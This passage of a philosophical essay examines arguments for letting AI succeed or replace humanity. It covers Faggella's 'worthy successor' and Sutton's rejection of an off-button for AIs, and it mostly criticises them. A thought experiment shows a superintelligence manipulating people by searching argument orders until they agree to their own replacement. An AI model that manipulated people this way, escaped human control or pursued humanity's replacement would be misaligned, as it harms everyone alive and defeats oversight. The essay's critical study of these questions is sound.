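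In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim that a successor would give meaning to the generations before it. But successors only have to exist to provide this meaning, and they could exist alongside humans rather than replace them.

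### Faggella, Sutton and their critics

The idea of replacement now has supporters in the technology world. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella argues that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. A report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes a symposium he held on this theme. His invitation said the event was about a "posthuman transition", not an AI that remains a tool forever.

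Faggella's definition makes human judgement the test, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's 2008 theory than to the early view. But his interview series, The Trajectory, describes its subject as the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". This is a different test, because a wise machine might deserve the future even if most people would rather keep it for themselves.

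It is also unclear whose preference counts. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article, the former congressman Brad Carson said at another of Faggella's symposiums, in New York, that AI could remain "just a tool for us". Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If so, most people do not now want a successor of any kind. Faggella could answer that they would change their minds if they met a worthy one, but he cannot know this in advance.

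He does not seem to think that every takeover would be acceptable. When the writer Robert Wright interviewed him in January 2026, the NonZero Newsletter listed topics including two traits of a worthy successor, whether it matters if AI is sentient, and "succession scenarios to avoid". So Faggella accepts claim 4 and a version of claim 5, provided the successor is good enough. He rejects permanent human control, but he can't consistently leave an AI's character to chance, as claim 6 would have required if claim 3 were false.

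Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025, sets a lower bar for accepting human extinction, at least in his published remarks. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay in which he compares AIs with children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

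Parents have no such button, but they do try to shape their children's characters, and the law stops grown children who try to kill people. Bostrom had used the same comparison in 1999 to defend giving AIs good values from the start. The remark about DNA also misses the main reason for objecting to extinction, since people who do not want to die are rarely worried about their DNA. Saving a man's genome to a computer file before killing him would not make the killing acceptable.

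In these remarks Sutton shares the early view's willingness to let humanity end and its objection to built-in controls. But he does not say that the AIs would have discovered a moral truth, so he does not rely on claims 1 to 3. His reasoning is closer to Moravec's than to Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky at least required that the machines be right.

In his *Wall Street Journal* essay, David Price called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, criticised them for being content to see machines replace humanity. Despite the word "Secretly" in that title, Sutton and Faggella state their views openly.

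On the podcast The Gray Area, the writer Sigal Samuel argued that the movement borrows from old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence, and that AI is a dangerous thing to worship. The religious parallel may explain why the idea attracts people, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Samuel's warning about worship is more relevant, because someone who reveres a machine will have trouble judging whether it deserves reverence.

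According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, she finds it troubling that prominent people cannot agree that humans should stay in control. Few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs could decide the matter for everyone. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes a public statement of 1 May by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Torres suspected that Altman wanted to calm public fears, and a statement of intent does not show what a company's machines will do.

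### A convincing proof

Imagine that a superintelligence publishes an argument that humanity should give way to a new kind of mind. Philosophers spend thirty years looking for mistakes in it. By then, nearly everyone who understands the argument accepts it, and the superintelligence can carry out the replacement.

On the early view, people should let the replacement go ahead, and they should never have built in a way to stop it. Their agreement is unnecessary, since the replacement would be just as right even if nobody understood the argument.

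On Yudkowsky's 2008 theory, whether humanity should be replaced by new minds depends on what the argument for replacement shows. If it proves only that some law of the universe favours the new minds, people have no moral reason to obey that law. If it shows that replacement would best serve everything people care about, including freedom, love and justice as well as survival, then replacement is right.

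They should also ask how the superintelligence convinced them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order, and that a superintelligence could search through a vast number of orders. It might have tried a million and published the only one that ends in agreement. People could spend thirty years checking the arguments and confirm every step without discovering this. He tentatively proposed that the AI consider all the orders together and see how far the conclusions agree. So people should refuse, at least until they know that other fair ways of presenting the arguments lead to the same result.

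If replacing humanity is the only right action, a moral rightness machine would do it without waiting thirty years for an answer, whether or not anybody agrees. A moral permissibility machine would do the same if replacement is the only permissible action, but if letting humans live is also permissible, it follows humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Bostrom would be inclined to accept the proof and hand over almost the entire universe, but keep one galaxy.

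Shiller's answer depends on how humanity would be replaced. If people simply had fewer children over several centuries, and the new minds had much better lives, he would recommend it while allowing those who want human children to have them. His argument does not support a superintelligence quickly killing everyone to use their atoms, because the harm to people now alive would be enormous.

Faggella counts a successor as worthy only if people would gladly prefer that it take over, and proof that replacement is right might not make them prefer it. A man can accept that he ought to give away his house and still dread doing it. If most people felt this way about handing over the future of life, a superintelligence could prove that replacement was right and still not meet Faggella's definition. Sutton's comparison with children makes the proof unnecessary, because adults may run their own lives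 without first winning an argument with their parents. The same comparison implies that a proof would not entitle the superintelligence to kill humans, because adults may not kill their parents even after winning an argument with them.
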